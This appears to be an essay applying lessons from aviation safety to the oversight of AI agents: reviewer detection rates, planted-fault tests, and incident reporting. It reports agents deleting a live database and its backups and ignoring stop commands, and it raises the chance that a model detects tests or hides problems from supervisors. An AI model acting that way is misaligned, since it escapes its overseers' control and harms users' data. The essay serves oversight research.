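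A reviewer's skill at telling faulty cases from sound ones, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the reviewer rejects, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases rejected, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50 per cent of faults and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound cases has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If the same reviewer becomes warier and rejects 20 per cent of sound cases, the share of faults caught rises to about 79 per cent with no gain in skill. Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands its testers refused but not how many harmless ones, so we can't distinguish poor judgement from a general reluctance to refuse.

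A test like this needs a fair number of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for a reviewer at that level, so the test would reveal a large decline but probably not a small one. The false alarms also matter in themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a case in which bias against automation caused harm, involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system.

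A correct response can still come too late. An organisation can test for this by starting a harmless action that looks unauthorised during normal work and timing how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. Some real actions would finish before anyone could respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Another agent kept deleting a user's email after repeated commands to stop. When an action is too fast for staff to stop, an automatic block or narrower access is more realistic than a faster human response.

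Near-universal approval appeared only with coding agents, and it proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. A high approval rate is a good reason to test reviewers with planted faults, but it shouldn't count as a separate warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time too. If review time falls while the approval rate holds steady, or doesn't rise when the agent's actions get more complicated, the reviewer may have stopped reading. They acknowledge that such measures can lose their value once they become targets.

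### Precursors and clean records

People treated the precursors mainly as crew errors in only two cases, Strasbourg and Nagoya. Before the loss of Flight 447, they focused on the probes. A Lion Air manager saw a routine technical problem, and OpenAI repaired a server. These explanations were mostly true but incomplete. A better description of the warning sign is that people explain each precursor separately and nobody asks whether the safeguard worked.

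Staff could therefore file each near miss under the safeguard that should have caught it, and note whether anyone used that safeguard and whether it helped. The thirteen incidents that the BEA studied would all have gone under "airspeed drill", with no sign that any crew had used it. But this method would also have raised a false alarm in 1981, when voluntary reports suggested that two-pilot crews strayed from their altitude more often. Its results therefore need a closer look before anyone changes a rule.

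A clean record was good evidence that two-pilot jets were safe but poor evidence that Air France's drill worked, because crews had landed safely without the drill. The relevant measure of a safeguard is how often the hazard arose and the safeguard stopped it.

If a safeguard has not failed in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode would put this upper limit at about 0.4 per cent if they were independent, but they were repeats of only 72 scenarios. If repeats usually have the same result, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the upper limit is closer to 4 per cent.

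Good results while an automated checker is working are also weak evidence about what happens when it fails. In a simulation with invented figures, Gan and Gan show an organisation with a better checker catching 99.3 per cent of errors, up from 86.8 per cent. But its staff get less practice, and when the checker first fails they catch only 21.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for staff used to the weaker checker. Gan and Gan also cite a study of real colonoscopies with a similar result. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent. Because the study was observational, different patients or less effort could explain part of the drop.

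The matching check is to withhold the usual checker on a sample of cases and see whether people still meet a minimum detection rate. Retraining them only after they fall below that rate takes too long. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and new training starts to help in the fourth month, after three monthly losses. To stay at or above the minimum until then, they must start about 37 per cent above it, since 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37.

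Sometimes the safeguard isn't switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated the eleven-month gap in filtering as more serious than the higher misalignment rating that led most coverage. Developers can check for such gaps with little effort by sending a request that the filters should block through every route by which people reach the model. Anthropic would probably have found the gap quickly this way.

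### Changes, stronger systems and independent evidence

Assessing changes one at a time was a clear warning sign only for the 737 MAX. The same sign would have been a false alarm for the DC-9-80, because the FAA counted changes in workload one by one but also had pilots fly the whole aircraft for days. It is still useful as a narrow sign for modified systems. After a change, reviewers can list the *unchanged* parts that now matter more, then test several failures together. For an agent, this review might follow a new tool, broader access or a longer time limit.

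The warning sign "last tested on a weaker system" should also be broadened to cover any safeguard that nobody has tested in conditions as hard as the ones it is for. The original wording fits neither Air France's training nor permission prompts. Air France's crews had practised on an equally capable aircraft, but in easier conditions, and Anthropic reported no earlier test of permission prompts on any system. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed experience with prior models among its arguments. That experience is fair evidence about similar models, but it gets weaker as new models become more capable.

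A developer can require a retest whenever capability grows by a set amount, such as a doubling of a model's time horizon. At the recent pace, that would mean a retest about every 3.6 months. The capability measure must still distinguish between models, which the saturated tests in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* no longer do. A backup trigger would also help, such as the first time a model completes a task the safety argument assumed it couldn't.

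Aviation offers a way to write such limits down. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that certification rules for AI systems cannot simply follow those for aircraft, but that aviation's standards for documents can carry over. One such standard is that a document should be valid only within a stated context. A company's permission policy could therefore state the longest task and broadest access for which anyone has tested it, and no longer apply beyond those limits.

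Relying on what the supervised system reports was a problem in several cases, but it is a useful warning sign mainly when one fault can affect both the system and the evidence people use to check it, as the bad sensor did on the 737 MAX. Every pilot relies on instruments, which are nearly always right, so treating all such reliance as a warning would produce constant false alarms. At San Francisco, the airspeed indicator was accurate, but the crew did not watch it closely enough.

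For agents, Mitchell and colleagues would compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. They would also occasionally give it a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and check whether it reports that it could not do so. A second reviewer helps only if they have different evidence. Gan and Gan point out that a person and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

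### Whether famous failures exaggerate the danger

Famous accidents are a biased sample because they lead to investigation reports hundreds of pages long, while usually no one writes about a procedure that carries over smoothly. Nine cases selected this way can't show how often carried-over procedures fail, and most such procedures may work well.

The two-pilot cockpit is the best counterexample to these warning signs. The FAA kept a test with known weaknesses, and the pilots' unions warned about it, but flying with two pilots became extremely safe. Applying the warning signs strictly in 1981 might have kept a third crew member in the cockpit for decades, at great expense and with no measurable benefit.

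Selection affects larger collections too. Wang and colleagues studied 695 AI incidents from two public databases and found the same 12 kinds of failure at low and high levels of autonomy. They stress that their counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure happens. When they checked 280 entries that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed roughly 230 in all. They also repeat the account of the Kiro outage that Amazon disputes. Adding more incidents would not fix any of this, because a database of failures contains no successes to compare them with.

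But some of the evidence doesn't depend on famous failures. Anthropic's testers, the volunteers who missed engine faults and the airline pilots in simulators were not chosen because something had gone wrong. These studies support the claim that people often check reliable automation badly, though they don't show how often this leads to disaster.

The selection objection also affects how to respond to a warning sign. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1 in 100 carried-over procedures hides a serious gap, and that a sign appears in 80 per cent of the dangerous procedures and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Among 10,000 procedures, the sign would flag 80 dangerous ones and 2,970 sound ones, so only about 2.6 per cent of flagged procedures would be dangerous. A real sign could easily be this weak. It would still justify an afternoon of planting faults to test the procedure, but not a ban on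 the system.

### How AI users and models differ from pilots and aircraft

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, argues for borrowing from aviation and applies Bainbridge's warnings to AI. Those warnings fit the cases above well, but the co-pilot comparison is less convincing because it suits an assistant that waits for direction better than an agent that works alone for hours.

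The most obvious difference is training. To fly, a US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, whereas almost anyone can start a coding agent. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervising automation concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions, not ordinary users who hand over open-ended tasks in plain language. Many AI users are closer to the drivers Kahn and colleagues describe, who learn about a new driving feature from optional software update notes. But training has limits, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

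AI also changes much faster than aviation. The FAA took 17 years to adopt a rule on design-induced error, and the same aircraft type may fly for decades. A slow, thorough certification process could approve an AI model that its developer has already replaced. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target" because capabilities change so quickly. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

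AI models are also harder to predict than cockpit automation. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that traditional certification is poorly suited to opaque and unpredictable technology. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the FAA already has most of the legal power it needs over AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but would have to update its approach to software assurance, testing, training and pilot licensing.

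Agents also make monitoring itself difficult. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns can come too late. They would have supervisors put more of their effort into setting rules and limits beforehand and revising them afterwards. While the agent works, set conditions would determine when to call in a person. This approach fits the evidence on permission prompts, but it depends on someone foreseeing the right conditions.

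Incident reporting seems the easiest aviation practice to copy. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, describes how US airlines, unions and government agencies formed a joint safety team in 1997 and agreed not to compete on safety. They now search data from every flight for precursors to accidents, and staff can report problems anonymously without punishment. Higgins would like a similar body for AI, and a button in every AI product for reporting unsafe results to it. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports a proposal to separate AI incident reports from legal liability and have independent authorities investigate incidents.

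This would improve on the present arrangement. Wang and colleagues compared two public databases. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Still, a report button would miss many failures that users don't notice. Companies may also hesitate to share logs that contain customers' data or trade secrets.

People disagree most about whether the analogy holds for tests. A model may be able to detect that it is being inspected, which an aircraft can't do. Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* rejects safety engineering as the closest analogue to AI safety, partly because safety engineers mostly manage unexpected interactions between the parts of a complex system, and those parts aren't trying to defeat them. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that, in everyday oversight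 too, an agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could hide a problem there.

This is a strong reason not to treat a model's test results like an aircraft's. It is a much weaker reason to reject the lessons about people, because a tired reviewer can approve a harmful command whether the agent is scheming or careless. Planted faults should therefore work better for measuring reviewers than models, although reviewers may also learn to recognise them.

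### What is easier with AI

AI developers can keep a full record of an agent's actions, whereas investigators of the Strasbourg accident could only infer the autopilot's mode. Developers can also rerun a bad decision with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Accident investigators can't do this because they can't put a real crew back in the same cockpit with the same memories.

Repeated trials are also quicker to run with AI agents. Boeing would have needed many ordinary crews and a lot of simulator time to measure how pilots respond to an MCAS fault, whereas a developer can run an agent through thousands of staged situations overnight. Those runs can include rare combinations of faults that an airline would struggle to fit into a training session. But they test only the model and its automatic safeguards, and testing human reviewers still takes people's time.

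A developer can often change a hosted safeguard for all its users at once, while China Airlines needed about four months to modify its A300-600 fleet after the Nagoya crash. But a bad change also reaches all those users at once. When Anthropic strengthened its auto mode classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks in Apollo Research's unseen set that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. A retest therefore has to include old cases as well as new ones.
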